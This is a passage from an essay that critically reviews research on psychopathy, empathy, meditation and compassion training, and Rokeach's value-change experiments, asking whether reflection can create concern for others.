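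With only 14 men in the psychopathic group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven personal dilemmas that involved harming one person for the sake of others, the psychopathic group said yes more often by 20 to 40 per cent. The published scores are also odd. Everyone in this group supposedly scored at least 26 on the PCL-R, and the average was 27.08. Scores like that can't have a standard deviation much above 4, but the table gives 8.61, which may only be a misprint.

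The wording of the question also matters. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you X?", so participants may have predicted what they would do rather than judged whether X is wrong. To guard against lying, the researchers added a questionnaire that covered topics such as the importance of keeping promises, and again found no significant difference. But a man who wanted to look good would give respectable answers to both sets of questions.

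The researchers inferred the "don't care" in the title from the men's crimes, their checklist scores and a stress test in which their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, didn't rise significantly. The dilemmas didn't measure caring. The crimes are weak evidence by themselves, because the other offenders had also committed murders and sexual offences and gave much the same answers to the dilemmas.

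Later work separates moral judgment from moral choice. People who score high on psychopathic traits answer much like anyone else when asked whether it is acceptable to push the man off the footbridge, but they more often say they would do it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports this pattern, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites other studies that found it. The pattern fits the idea that these people have moral knowledge but lack the motive to act on it, although it does not fit well with the Dutch study, which asked about choice and found no difference.

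*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a more direct test on American online workers. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with more psychopathic traits judged differently only because they misunderstood society's rules, their traits should have affected both sets of answers equally. The results suggested that their judgments differ partly because they misunderstand those rules and partly because their own standards differ.

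Most high scorers probably know well enough what other people consider wrong, though a few may have gaps. Explaining to them that fraud is wrong would therefore tell them very little. They are much like the swindler with the flawless proof, except that they already knew this without a proof.

### Feeling with someone on request

Meffert and colleagues (2013) asked whether offenders with psychopathy can't share other people's feelings or just don't. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched short films of two hands. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* explains that one hand touched the other in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way, and that participants first watched as they would watch a favourite film. The researchers then showed the films again and told participants to feel with the people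 in them. Finally, participants experienced similar touches on their own hands, which showed the researchers the brain regions that respond to being touched.

When the offenders just watched, these regions responded less strongly than in the comparison group. When the researchers told them to empathise, the gap became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that people with psychopathy have a reduced tendency to share others' feelings spontaneously but a fairly normal ability to do so on purpose.

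*Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton et al., 2018) reports similar evidence from 106 men in a high-security prison. Each man looked at a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a figure who could see only some of them. Most people are slower to report how many dots they can see themselves when the figure sees a different number, because they automatically register what it sees. The higher a man's PCL-R psychopathy score, the less this slowed him down. High scorers could still report what the figure saw when asked, and their own view interfered about as much as it did for other men.

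Counting dots from somebody else's position isn't sympathy, and the responses to the films may not be either. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* warns that Meffert's evidence is purely neural, so any conclusion about what the offenders felt is somewhat speculative. A brain region that responds to one's own pain may also respond for other reasons, such as alarm or close attention.

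Shane and Groat partly addressed this worry by asking participants how they felt. Their 67 participants looked at 72 pictures, most of them unpleasant. Before each picture, they were told to watch naturally or to increase or decrease whatever emotion it caused. Afterwards they rated their emotion from 1 to 4. The 15 people with the highest psychopathy scores showed weaker brain responses than the others when they just watched. When they tried to increase their emotion, their responses rose in several of the relevant regions, as everyone else's did, and their ratings matched their brain activity at least as closely as the other participants' ratings matched theirs.

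But Shane and Groat deliberately didn't tell participants how to increase an emotion. One man might have thought about the injured person in the picture, while another might have imagined being injured himself or just made himself angry.

An earlier experiment makes the selfish method look quite likely. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. In some blocks of pictures the prisoners had to imagine the accident happening to themselves, and in others to someone else. When the 37 prisoners who scored highest for psychopathy imagined their own pain, the regions usually involved in empathy for pain responded, some of them more strongly than in low scorers. When they imagined someone else's pain, several of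 these regions responded less than in low scorers.

This seems to contradict Meffert's result, since the instruction to think of someone else didn't close the gap. But Meffert's participants were told to feel with the person on the screen, while Decety and colleagues told theirs only to imagine the accident happening to someone else, which a person could do with little emotion. It is also possible that Meffert's offenders managed the task by pretending that the hand was theirs. If so, both results are right, and high scorers respond normally to pain as long as they can imagine it as their own.

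Decety and colleagues also found that when high scorers imagined another person's pain, they showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards. The researchers suggest that some of these men may enjoy the thought of other people's distress. Activity in one region is weak evidence of enjoyment, and its correlation with the emotional and interpersonal traits was small (0.21). But if the suggestion is right even for a few of these men, they are much like Arpaly's sadist at the film about factory workers, and vividly picturing a victim would give them a reason to harm someone again instead of making them kinder.

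The findings may also be narrower than the phrase "the psychopathic brain" implies. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* reports that among female prisoners, higher psychopathy scores were associated with differences in how brain regions worked together, but not with weaker responses in those regions. Dolan (2021), in *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another’s perspective*, describes research linking psychopathy to reduced brain activity when people took the perspective of someone who was afraid.

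### An ability without a reason to use it

If Meffert's reading is correct, the ability is there but mostly unused. This is more hopeful than a missing ability, which reflection couldn't use. A man could in principle give himself the researchers' instruction each evening.

But he would need a reason to do it. In the scanner, his reason was that somebody had asked him to. At home, the swindler might decide to feel with his neighbour because it would help him guess when she was about to call the bank. He would use the ability only when it was useful to him, and it would make him a more effective swindler. Most people can't choose like this. They notice that the old woman is frightened whether or not they want to, and it spoils the enjoyment of taking her money.

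The swindler might start for selfish reasons and then find that her fear upset him. That would give him what Schmidtz's account requires, a motive that outlasts the reason for acquiring it. But he would also have a strong motive to stop, and he could stop more easily than most people. Agent 2 faced the same temptation to look away, and the swindler has no Approval Reward to help him resist it.

None of the brain studies measured whether participants became kinder. A man might wince at a film of crushed fingers and still do nothing for the next injured person he meets. *Rational, emotional, or both?* makes the similar point that people with psychopathy can respond to emotional information when they attend to it but don't seem to use it when they make decisions. If that is right, producing the feeling isn't enough. It also has to influence what the person decides to do, and a momentary response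 in a scanner is no evidence that it would.

### Treatment

Researchers have long disputed whether treatment can change people with psychopathy. Citing Harris and Rice, Shane and Groat summarise the usual view that psychopathic offenders respond less well than others to standard therapy. They also call more recent work by Caldwell and colleagues encouraging and mention a dissenting opinion by Polaschek. Decety and colleagues say pessimism about treatment is the norm in this field.

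Even if a treatment programme clearly succeeded, it would be hard to tell how much reflection contributed, because these programmes combine many things. A unit for violent young men might hold daily discussions of their past behaviour, teach them to manage anger, employ patient staff who stay for years, and grant an evening of television after each day without a fight. If its graduates committed fewer crimes, that would be reason enough to run it, but only the discussions are mainly reflection. The television is an incentive, the anger classes teach a skill, and the staff may be the first adults some of these men have trusted.

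Fewer crimes also wouldn't show that the men had come to care about anybody, since they might only have learned that they lose their evenings if they fight. Frequent small rewards might work better than prison sentences for someone who learns poorly from punishment, without making him care more about others. To find out whether the men had come to care, researchers would have to take away the rewards and include a comparison group that got everything except the discussions.

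Cima and colleagues want clinicians to distinguish patients who lack moral knowledge from patients who have it but aren't moved by it. The distinction matters because moral discussion is a sensible treatment for the first group but a poor one for the second.

Decety and colleagues propose a technique that comes closer to reflection. High scorers respond strongly when they imagine their own pain, so a therapist might start there. A man who once slammed a door on someone's hand would imagine his own hand in the door, feel alarmed, and learn to connect that alarm with slamming doors on people. The technique may well be worth trying with some patients.

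Byrnes's model gives a reason to doubt that the effect would last. The exercise could make the thought of slamming the door unpleasant. But the next time the man slammed it on someone else's hand, he would feel no pain, so his brain would start to unlearn the connection. Regular practice might maintain it, but he would need a reason to practise. Even if the aversion lasted, it would cover only one kind of act and would not amount to concern for other people.

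### Losing social emotion through injury

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, makes some people less responsive to others. They show less empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and like many people with psychopathy they have trouble controlling their impulses. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) gave such patients the same dilemmas that the Dutch offenders later answered. Cima and colleagues report that the patients judged most cases normally. The main difference was that they were more willing to accept a direct, unpleasant harm to one person for the benefit of several, such as pushing the man off the footbridge.

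Cima and colleagues expected that if a lack of social emotion produced those answers, the psychopathic offenders would give them too. The offenders didn't, at least not reliably enough to detect in a sample of 14 men. So two groups with dulled feelings for others seem to reason differently about the same cases, and a lack of social emotion can't fully explain either group's answers. Cima and colleagues suggest that psychopathy may leave intact some emotions that the injury damages.

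An adult patient has usually had decades of ordinary feeling before the injury. He learned as a child that hurting people is bad, and he probably felt bad when he did it. In Byrnes's model, something like his reward function changed after most of his values had formed. He may still give the right answers on paper after losing the motives that once went with them, because giving the right answer requires no sacrifice.

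Someone injured in infancy has had no such upbringing, so they are a closer match for the swindler. Anderson and colleagues (1999) linked early damage to the prefrontal cortex with impaired social and moral behaviour. But an injury affects more than social motives. A child who can't control his impulses will also have more trouble making friends, and so will get less practice at friendship. His later indifference might come from the damage itself or from the childhood that followed it.

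### From very little to none

In the ideal trial, people with very high psychopathy scores would reflect for an hour a day with no therapist, incentive or audience. If they got no kinder, it might be because they had no social motives for reflection to work on. But they might equally have been impulsive and spent the hour thinking about something else.

Even if people with reduced social emotion did become kinder, this would not show that reflection can create concern for others from nothing. Sinhababu could say that they had always had a little concern, and a PCL-R score could not rule that out.

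We also can't learn much by looking for people with even higher scores and assuming that the trend continues. In the study by Decety and colleagues, a prisoner's score for the interpersonal and emotional traits accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how strongly his anterior insula, a region involved in empathy for pain, responded when he imagined someone else's injury, so somebody with the maximum score might still respond quite strongly.

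The evidence supports the view that people can know an act is wrong without caring about it, and can share a feeling when asked without sharing it the rest of the time. This counts against the hope that a person who thinks clearly and pictures his victims accurately must come to care about them. Almost everyone, including most people with psychopathy, probably has a concern for others that is weak but real, and the evidence leaves open whether practice can strengthen it.

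## Trials of meditation and compassion training

Whether meditation strengthens people's concern for others may depend on the kind of meditation, because researchers use the word for exercises with very different instructions.

### Watching the breath and wishing people well

In attention training, a person focuses on something, usually her breath, notices when her mind wanders, and brings it back. In mindfulness meditation, she also observes whatever thoughts and feelings come up without judging them. The instructions for these two practices don't mention other people. In loving-kindness meditation, she deliberately calls up warm feelings towards herself, people she loves and strangers. Compassion meditation is very similar, though some researchers think it focuses more on sharing others' suffering.

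Only loving-kindness and compassion meditation give the meditator a moral aim. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) repeats an example from the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, about a sniper who is fully aware of his body, feelings and intentions as he pulls the trigger. His awareness doesn't stop him from shooting, but sincerely wishing his target well would make it harder.

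If attention training alone made people kinder, that would be some evidence against the view that meditation is a value-neutral skill. But if people became kinder only when they practiced goodwill, the kindness might have come from whoever chose the instructions.

### Pooling the trials

Kreplin and colleagues found 22 randomised trials, with 1,685 participants, that measured the social effects of meditation in healthy adults. They pooled the results of 16. The average effect was r = 0.26, which they call moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, the average meditator scored higher than roughly 70 per cent of the comparison group. Compassion (0.37) and empathy (0.44) improved. The effects on connectedness, aggression and prejudice were smaller, and chance could explain them.

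The result for compassion is less impressive than it sounds. In most of those trials, participants practised kind feelings for weeks and then filled in a questionnaire about the same feelings, so they could probably tell which answers the researchers hoped for. The main questionnaire also measured self-compassion, or kindness towards oneself, which someone who swindles others can also have.

Kreplin and colleagues also report that compassion rose only when an author of the study had taught the meditation, and only when the comparison group was on a waiting list rather than doing an activity such as watching a nature video. Their figures don't really support either claim. The estimated effect on compassion was 0.37 in trials with an active comparison group and 0.36 in trials with a waiting list. The estimate for active groups is less precise, so the true effect there could be zero. The estimate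 was 0.42 when an author taught the meditation and 0.26 when someone else did, a difference that chance could explain.

Their criticisms of how researchers ran the trials are harder to dismiss. They rated 61 per cent of the studies as weak and none as strong, and only one study checked whether participants expected meditation to help them. One team called a result with a p-value of 0.069 "marginally significant" when it favoured meditation. On the next page, the team called another result with the same p-value not significant, because there it suited them to find no difference.

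A later meta-analysis, *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (Berry et al., 2020), found more favourable results. It pooled data from 3,100 people and looked at what they did as well as how they described themselves. Mindfulness training without ethical teaching had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group. The training made people more likely to help someone who was suffering, and less prejudiced and vengeful, but it didn't reliably make them more generous or more willing to help with practical tasks.

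This is some evidence against the view that only goodwill practice makes people kinder. It is roughly what we should expect if attention helps ordinary people act on concern they already have. For example, a woman thinking about her next meeting may walk past a man who has fallen over, but if she notices him, she stops because she already cared about people in his situation.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Berry and colleagues got reliable estimates for single sessions where researchers measured behaviour immediately afterwards. The review *Spreading positive change* also describes effects in beginners who practised once, for a few minutes. It treats short programmes as a promising way to reach large groups, and they may well be, but a few minutes is very little time to acquire a new fundamental value. More likely, people briefly became more attentive or felt better.

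### Three kinds of training compared

Training the same people in attention and goodwill, one after the other, is a good way to separate the effects of the two. The ReSource Project did this over nine months. *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) reports the results for 332 participants on 13 measures of prosociality.

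The training had three modules, each lasting three months. Presence trained attention to the breath and body. Affect trained compassion, gratitude and the motivation to help. Perspective trained people to understand their own and other people's thoughts. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, participants began each module with a three-day silent retreat, then attended a weekly two-hour class and practised daily with an app.

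The design addresses several of the problems that Kreplin and colleagues raised. According to *Differential benefits of mental training types*, the two main groups both started with Presence and then took Affect and Perspective in opposite orders, so each served as an active comparison for the other. A further group took only Affect, which allowed a comparison with Presence. The researchers also told the teachers not to allude to compassion during Presence, according to *Differential Effects of Attention-, Compassion-, and Socio-Cognitively Based Mental Practices*. Many mindfulness teachers probably allude to it without thinking.

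Altruistic behaviour rose after Affect. The University of Würzburg reports that the researchers could measure no such progress after three months of attention training (Presence) or three months of practice at working out what others think (Perspective).

This result is compatible with that of Berry and colleagues, who also found no reliable effect of mindfulness on generosity. But it is stronger evidence that the content of the practice matters, because the modules took similar amounts of time and effort.

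The Affect module is weaker evidence about reflection. Participants did a daily exercise with a partner as well as meditating, and talking to someone every day for three months may itself have made them kinder. They also knew that the module was meant to make them more caring, which researchers can't hide from people practising compassion, so some may have behaved generously because they thought it was expected.

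The participants had also volunteered for nine months of mental training. Comparing modules within this group is fair, but it shows only how the training affects people who volunteer, and they may already want to be kinder. The swindler might sign up to sleep better, but he would do the compassion exercises without wanting to be kinder.

### Does the goodwill last?

We can't tell from most trials whether people stay kinder. In the trials Kreplin and colleagues reviewed, the training lasted between three minutes and three months, and a habit can easily persist for a few weeks after a course ends.

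Sun (2026), in *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, followed students for much longer. The trial assigned 34 classes in four Chinese secondary schools, with 876 students, to eight weeks of either compassion training or equally intensive relaxation training. A year later, scores for prosocial moral development had risen 2.6 points (0.28 standard deviations) more in the compassion group. The gains were largest during the training and then partly faded. Since the comparison group had learned to relax, calmness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

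Still, a student could gain those points without helping anyone more often. Another recent randomised trial, *Assessing the effect of Loving-Kindness Meditation on pain and social well-being*, found no significant difference in daily helping between people who had learned loving-kindness meditation and those who hadn't. The estimate slightly favoured the meditators. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people may have had fewer chances to help each other, so it doesn't show that the practice fails. But it is a reason to keep checking whether people's behaviour changes.

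### Meditating away the guilt

People who learn to let feelings pass might also let go of the feelings that make them behave decently. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, Lapalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments that tested this with guilt, on more than 1,400 people.

In the first experiment, a session of mindfulness reduced guilt. In three more, it also made people less willing to make amends in situations that would normally make them feel guilty. Two others suggested that this was because they felt less guilty. In another, mindfulness weakened the link between doing wrong and wanting to put it right, and guilt explained this better than other emotions did.

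In the last experiment, Hafenbrack and colleagues compared breathing meditation with loving-kindness meditation. People who practised loving-kindness were more willing to make amends, apparently because they felt more love and thought more about others. This doesn't show that loving-kindness made them more willing than they would have been without meditating, since it may only have reduced their willingness less than breathing meditation would have.

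The experiments measured effects shortly after meditation, and mostly measured people's willingness to act, which takes less effort than acting. They also don't show that breathing meditation makes people worse in general. Hafenbrack and other colleagues had reported in 2020 that mindfulness made people more helpful. Both results could be right. By clearing the mind, meditation may make someone more likely to help when she notices that a colleague is struggling, but less likely to help when her motive is that she can't stop thinking about a promise she broke.

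A person can lose the guilt and keep the value behind it. A man who feels calmer about having missed his daughter's play may love her as much as before. But guilt is a large part of what makes some people act on their values.

### "I" and "we"

If attention training mainly helps people act on motives they already have, it should make some people more helpful and others less. *Minding Your Own Business?* (Poulin et al., 2021) reports this pattern. The study distinguished people with an independent self-image, who define themselves mostly as separate individuals, from people with an interdependent self-image, who define themselves more through relationships and groups.

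In their first study, 366 American students listened to a 15-minute recording that either guided them through mindful breathing or told them to let their minds wander. The researchers described both as meditation so that both groups would expect similar benefits. The students then read about a charity for poor and homeless people, and could stay to stuff envelopes for its fundraising appeal. Compared with students who had let their minds wander, those who had done mindful breathing stuffed about 15 per cent fewer envelopes if they had an independent self-image, and about 17 per cent more if they had an interdependent one. Mindfulness had no significant effect on how much compassion the students reported.

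In the second study, 325 students clicked on all the pronouns in a short story about a trip to the city. Half read a version that used "I", and half a version that used "we". They then meditated online and could volunteer to ask the university's alumni for donations. Mindfulness raised the odds of volunteering by 40 per cent after the "we" story and lowered them after the "I" story. The article reports a 33 per cent drop, but its odds ratio of 0.77 implies 23 per cent.

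These results are probably much less certain than the article suggests. Poulin and colleagues analyzed the envelope counts with Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average. The number of envelopes people stuff varies far more than that. *Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior*, a later study by Poulin, Ministero and colleagues with a similar task, reports an average of 26 envelopes and a standard deviation of 20, so the variance was about 15 times the average. If the first study had a similar spread, its margins of error should be nearly four times wider than reported, and neither effect would be clearly different from zero.

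Another problem with the second study is that the researchers calculated the margin of error by grouping students by academic term. This correction doesn't work properly with only two terms. For 325 students in four equal groups, with about 30 per cent volunteering overall, an ordinary calculation gives a margin of error so wide that chance could easily produce the whole pattern.

The later study doesn't settle the question. Among its 149 students, those who were more mindful in daily life didn't stuff significantly more envelopes overall, but among students who identified strongly with their groups, greater mindfulness was linked to stuffing more. However, the researchers used a closely related method and tried seven ways of dividing the students. They also didn't assign students to be mindful, so other differences between the students might explain the link.

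Clicking on the word "we" in a story doesn't give anyone a new fundamental value. If the pattern is real, the story can only have changed which motives were on the students' minds, and the meditation then seems to have amplified those motives. Poulin and colleagues suggest that it did so by making people more aware of themselves, though they didn't measure self-awareness. Someone can think of herself as a separate individual and still care a great deal about others, so people with an independent self-image aren't like the swindler.

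Helping also depended on the setting. In the laboratory, where an assistant handed over the envelopes, 84 per cent of the students in the first study helped. Online, only 30 per cent volunteered. Volunteering took more time and was easier to avoid without anyone noticing. Some of the students in the laboratory may have cared more about what the assistant thought than about the homeless.

### Creating compassion or uncovering it

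None of these trials tests the claim that compassion is what remains once a person loses certain delusions, because no one expects participants to lose many of those delusions in eight weeks.

One speaker in *Should rationalists be spiritual / Spirituality as overcoming delusion* thinks people evolved to deceive themselves in various ways. For example, people resist unpleasant sensations because they think it will end their suffering, when the resistance causes it.

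Suppose a mother has had a toothache for a month and keeps snapping at her children. A dentist treats the tooth, and she becomes patient again. She cared about her children all along, but the pain kept interfering with her concern for them. If insight works like the dentist's treatment, it uncovers an existing value rather than creating one.

For most people, uncovering a value might be enough. Plenty of harm comes from people who are frightened, jealous or in pain, and if they become kinder, their families will care little whether that kindness is new or was already there. The difference matters for someone like the swindler, who has no kindness to uncover.

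As with Roberta and the film, we could tell whether meditation uncovered a person's kindness or created it only by knowing what she was like beforehand. If meditation uncovered it, she should also have been kind at other times when the pressure lifted, such as on holiday or after good news. If she had been indifferent to people even when she was rested and safe, and became kind only after years of practice, meditation more likely created it. Researchers would need to follow people closely for years before they started meditating, which is difficult because very few people tell researchers in advance that they plan to seek enlightenment.

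Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the insight. The speaker says that spiritual practice builds new ways of seeing things as well as taking old ones apart, and warns that traditions often claim only to investigate the mind while leaving plenty of room for ideology to influence what people find there. If a meditator has heard for ten years that all beings are connected and then feels compassion for all of them, that compassion may come from insight or from the teaching.

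The ReSource teachers kept compassion out of the attention module, and altruism didn't measurably rise. That counts slightly against the idea that compassion emerges by itself, but three months of watching the breath may produce very little insight. Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2025) come closer to testing insight in *The Moderating Role of Personality*. They compared a programme that included ethical practices with one that added "wisdom" practices, which aim at insight into the nature of the mind and self. People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, gained more in prosociality when the programme included wisdom practices as well as ethical ones. This fits the idea that insight uncovers kindness, since anxious people may have more that gets in the way of theirs. But the finding concerns only one personality type, and because both programmes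 taught ethics, it can't show what insight would do alone.

Removing delusions might also remove restraints on behavior. The speaker suspects that self-hatred and similar kinds of misery help restrain people, and that someone who sheds them becomes more willing to do things that others despise. A timid man could then defy a cruel boss, but a vain man could just as easily lose the embarrassment that had kept him honest. In Byrnes's terms, much of what insight removes might be the shame through which Approval Reward works. The person would then be kind only if they had some kindness that didn't depend on shame.

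### Long practice and bad conduct

The swindler has practiced for ten years, far longer than anyone does in a trial. To study the effects of that much meditation, we have to look at monks and teachers, who were not randomly assigned to meditate.

Zen is a school of Buddhism that puts unusual weight on seated meditation. In the decades before 1945, Japan's main Zen institutions supported the country's wars, and some teachers presented selflessness as a reason to obey orders and face death calmly. In 1992 the Sōtō school, one of the largest, publicly apologised for siding with a state that was waging aggressive war.

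This history is a poor guide to how much difference Zen made. The government punished dissent, and other religious institutions supported the wars too. Some of the priests who endorsed the wars may have meditated very little. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether serious meditators were more or less warlike than other Japanese people of their age and education.

Many Zen priests blessed the war, even though their moral teaching included a Buddhist precept against killing. This counts against the claim that long practice reliably makes people see through a bad cause, and it is a reason for caution about practices that have a moral aim. A man who stops thinking of himself as separate from others may identify with all living things, but he may also identify with his regiment. A lot depends on whom he includes in "we", as it did with the students and their pronouns.

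Misconduct by respected teachers raises a similar problem. Joshu Sasaki, a Japanese Zen master, taught in Los Angeles for about half a century. In 2013, senior members of his community publicly acknowledged his sexual misconduct with female students. Other Buddhist traditions have had comparable scandals.

These cases show that a person can reach a very high rank in a contemplative tradition and still exploit people who trust him. They can't show that meditation makes people worse, or even that it fails to make most people better. There is no reliable count of how many teachers behave this way, and scandals attract more attention than decades of good conduct. Teachers also have unusual power over their students, which might corrupt people who had never meditated. And someone like Sasaki might have behaved even worse without his training.

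Defenders sometimes answer that such a teacher was never truly enlightened. That may be so, but if being enlightened partly means behaving well, the claim that enlightened people behave well is true by definition and can't help us predict who will. The speaker in the dialogue admits to a little of this circularity in defining spirituality as the kind that leads to love.

The same speaker suggests, more usefully, that practice tends to bring up whatever causes friction in a person's mind, while things that fit comfortably with his existing beliefs and defences can go unnoticed unless he looks for them. A teacher whose students admire and obey him may feel little friction about how he treats them. The swindler worked on his insomnia because it bothered him, but what he did to his neighbour never did, so he could meditate for another ten years without having any reason to look at it.

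## Experiments on moral reasoning and self-examination

In 1966, Milton Rokeach, a psychologist at Michigan State University, began experiments in which he tried to show people long-standing inconsistencies in their own values that they hadn't noticed. He noted that psychologists usually tried to change attitudes by getting people to act against their own views, or by telling them that people who mattered to them thought differently.

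### Freedom first, equality eleventh

McLellan's 1974 thesis, *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, written while he was working with Rokeach, describes the main experiment step by step. Students ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, by how important each was to them. They then guessed how other Michigan State students would rank them on average. The experimenter showed them the actual averages for 298 students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. He said this suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

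After comparing these averages with their own rankings, the students said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether they were involved in it. A second table then showed how students with different answers had ranked freedom and equality. All groups tended to rank freedom highly, but opponents of civil rights ranked equality very low, while activists ranked it even higher than freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might be indifferent to other people's freedom. The students compared their own rankings with this table too, then marked whether they were satisfied with where they had ranked each value. A control group only ranked the values.

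Rokeach measured the students' values and attitudes again after three weeks, after three to five months, and after 15 to 17 months. Students who went through the full session generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before, and the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, their attitudes to race had also moved further towards equality than the control group's. Rokeach recorded some of their conduct for up to 21 months and found that they were significantly more likely than the control group to do things such as join the NAACP, a leading American civil rights organisation.

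That is a remarkable result for a single session. The students joined outside the experiment, so they weren't just telling the experimenter what he wanted to hear. But joining might have impressed their friends, so it doesn't show that they would help with nothing to gain.

The rankings are harder to interpret. They measure stated values, and a student who puts equality third may want it for its own sake or because he expects to benefit from it. Rokeach reported that many people found the ranking difficult and suspected they had done it more or less at random. Moving freedom and equality up also forces other values down, even if the student cares about those values as much as before.

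### Where the conflict came from

Ranking freedom first and equality eleventh isn't inconsistent. A student could want everyone to be free and not mind much if some people are richer than others. The two ranks conflict only if a low rank for equality means indifference to other people's freedom, an interpretation that came from the experimenter.

Rokeach thought the important conflict was between the students' rankings and their picture of themselves as fair-minded and democratic. When their rankings suggested otherwise, they became dissatisfied with themselves and ranked equality higher. On his account, people change whatever clashes with their idea of who they are, rather than simply giving up the less important of two clashing beliefs.

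McLellan tested which parts of the session were necessary. He randomly assigned 300 students to the full session, a control session, or one of three versions that each left out one part. In one version, students never ranked their own values. He expected this version to work anyway, because people already know roughly what they care about, and because he and Rokeach had got as much change from such a version in 1972 (though without a control group). In another, students didn't see how their peers had ranked the values. In the last, they saw all the figures but had to interpret them in writing themselves.

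As McLellan had predicted, neither the version without the peers' rankings nor the version without the experimenter's interpretation had significantly changed the students' rankings of freedom or equality four weeks later.

The students who interpreted the figures for themselves came closest to reflecting alone. They had their own rankings, everyone else's, and the link with civil rights in front of them, and they didn't change detectably. McLellan's explanation is that people defend themselves against unwelcome discoveries, which is harder when the experimenter states the conflict openly. Or the students may have seen no conflict because nobody told them what a low rank for equality meant. The test was also fairly small, with about 60 students in each version if he divided them evenly, so it could have missed a modest change.

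The other failure is a problem for Rokeach, who had presented his method as an alternative to telling people what others value. McLellan thinks the peers' rankings had a different effect. "Equality" is a vague label, and seeing the values of people he knows expressed in the same labels may convince a student that his own ranking reflects something real about him. Simple conformity isn't a good explanation, since a student who copied the average would put equality eleventh. But if he admired the activists in the second table, he might have copied them.

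An earlier experiment suggests that table had some importance. When Rokeach left it out, students still ranked equality higher afterwards, but the increase was somewhat smaller. Three months later, their attitudes to black people and equal rights had not changed significantly.

### Students who saw nothing wrong

If Rokeach was right, his method shouldn't work on people who don't think of themselves as fair-minded. McLellan accepts this, saying the experimenter can bring out a self-image that students already have but can't give them a new one. But Rokeach never measured the students' self-images. He assumed that most had grown up learning to see themselves as fair.

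The assumption made failures easy to explain away. Waddell tried the method on black students at a university in the American South, aiming to get them to rank "black value system" higher and "a world at peace" lower. Their rankings differed from the control group's right after the session, but not three or six weeks later, and their attitudes never differed. Waddell saw this as a weakness in the theory. McLellan replied that the students had probably never thought of themselves as opposed to peace, so the session gave them no reason to be dissatisfied.

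He may be right, but his reply, like Sinhababu's about Roberta, is hard to disprove unless researchers sort people by self-image before the session.

Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, did this with students who had put equality among their bottom six values. He divided them by whether that low ranking seemed to conflict with how they saw themselves. Five weeks after the session, the students with a conflict ranked equality significantly higher than before, but the others did not. This doesn't quite prove that the two groups responded differently, because the others may have changed by an amount too small to detect. Still, it is what Rokeach's theory predicts, and it suggests that much of the change came from the students' wish to live up to their idea of themselves.

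The students in Grube's second group are the closest match to the swindler in these experiments. They may have been kind, since someone can rank equality low because she puts her family or her faith first, but the session gave them nothing to regret. The swindler would also mark himself satisfied with his ranking, which would have comfort and excitement at the top and equality at the bottom.

### Being fair and looking fair

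Someone who wants to be fair and someone who wants to seem fair could respond to the session in the same way. *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, a master's thesis from Memorial University of Newfoundland, tested whether worry about being judged could produce the changes by itself. Each participant read a message designed to create high concern about being evaluated, low concern, or neither. The message also hinted that participants should rank "a world of beauty" higher or lower, or gave no hint.

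Among people who received the upward hint, those with high concern about being judged ranked beauty higher than those with low concern did, and the difference was still there six weeks later. This high-concern group was also the only one whose conduct had changed by then. So an experimenter can apparently produce lasting changes in rankings and conduct without showing anyone an inconsistency. This doesn't prove that Rokeach's students changed for the same reason, because most people probably have weaker opinions about beauty than about civil rights, and those opinions may be easier to change.

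Brown (1972), in *Attitude Change and Values*, replaced parts of Rokeach's message. The effect survived when he replaced freedom with happiness, so the supposed contradiction between freedom and equality can't have been essential. It disappeared when he also replaced civil rights with labour unions. Brown suggests that the original message worked by making students feel selfish. That is easy to believe, because the message told them that they wanted freedom for themselves and not for others.

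Byrnes's Approval Reward would produce this kind of discomfort. McLellan reports that Rokeach and a colleague, Cochrane, found that students changed about as much when they met the experimenter face to face as when they sat anonymously in a class. If they were only performing for him, they should have changed more face to face. The result counts against fear of the experimenter's opinion as the cause, but not against Byrnes's account, since he thinks people also respond to approval they only imagine.

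It is also unclear whether the students' values or their opinions changed first. *The Rhetorical Use of Values to Justify Social and Intergroup Attitudes* (Kristiansen and Zanna, 1994) reviews evidence that people use values to justify attitudes they already hold. In an example from *Values* (Maio, 2002), one side of an abortion debate appeals to the sanctity of life and the other to freedom. Some of these people may have chosen their side first and the value afterwards. Similarly, a student who had come to support civil rights for some other reason might rank equality higher to match. The timing in Rokeach's main experiment favours his view that values change first, since the students' values had already shifted when the gap in racial attitudes appeared at the later tests. But their opinions may have shifted earlier by less than his questionnaire could detect.

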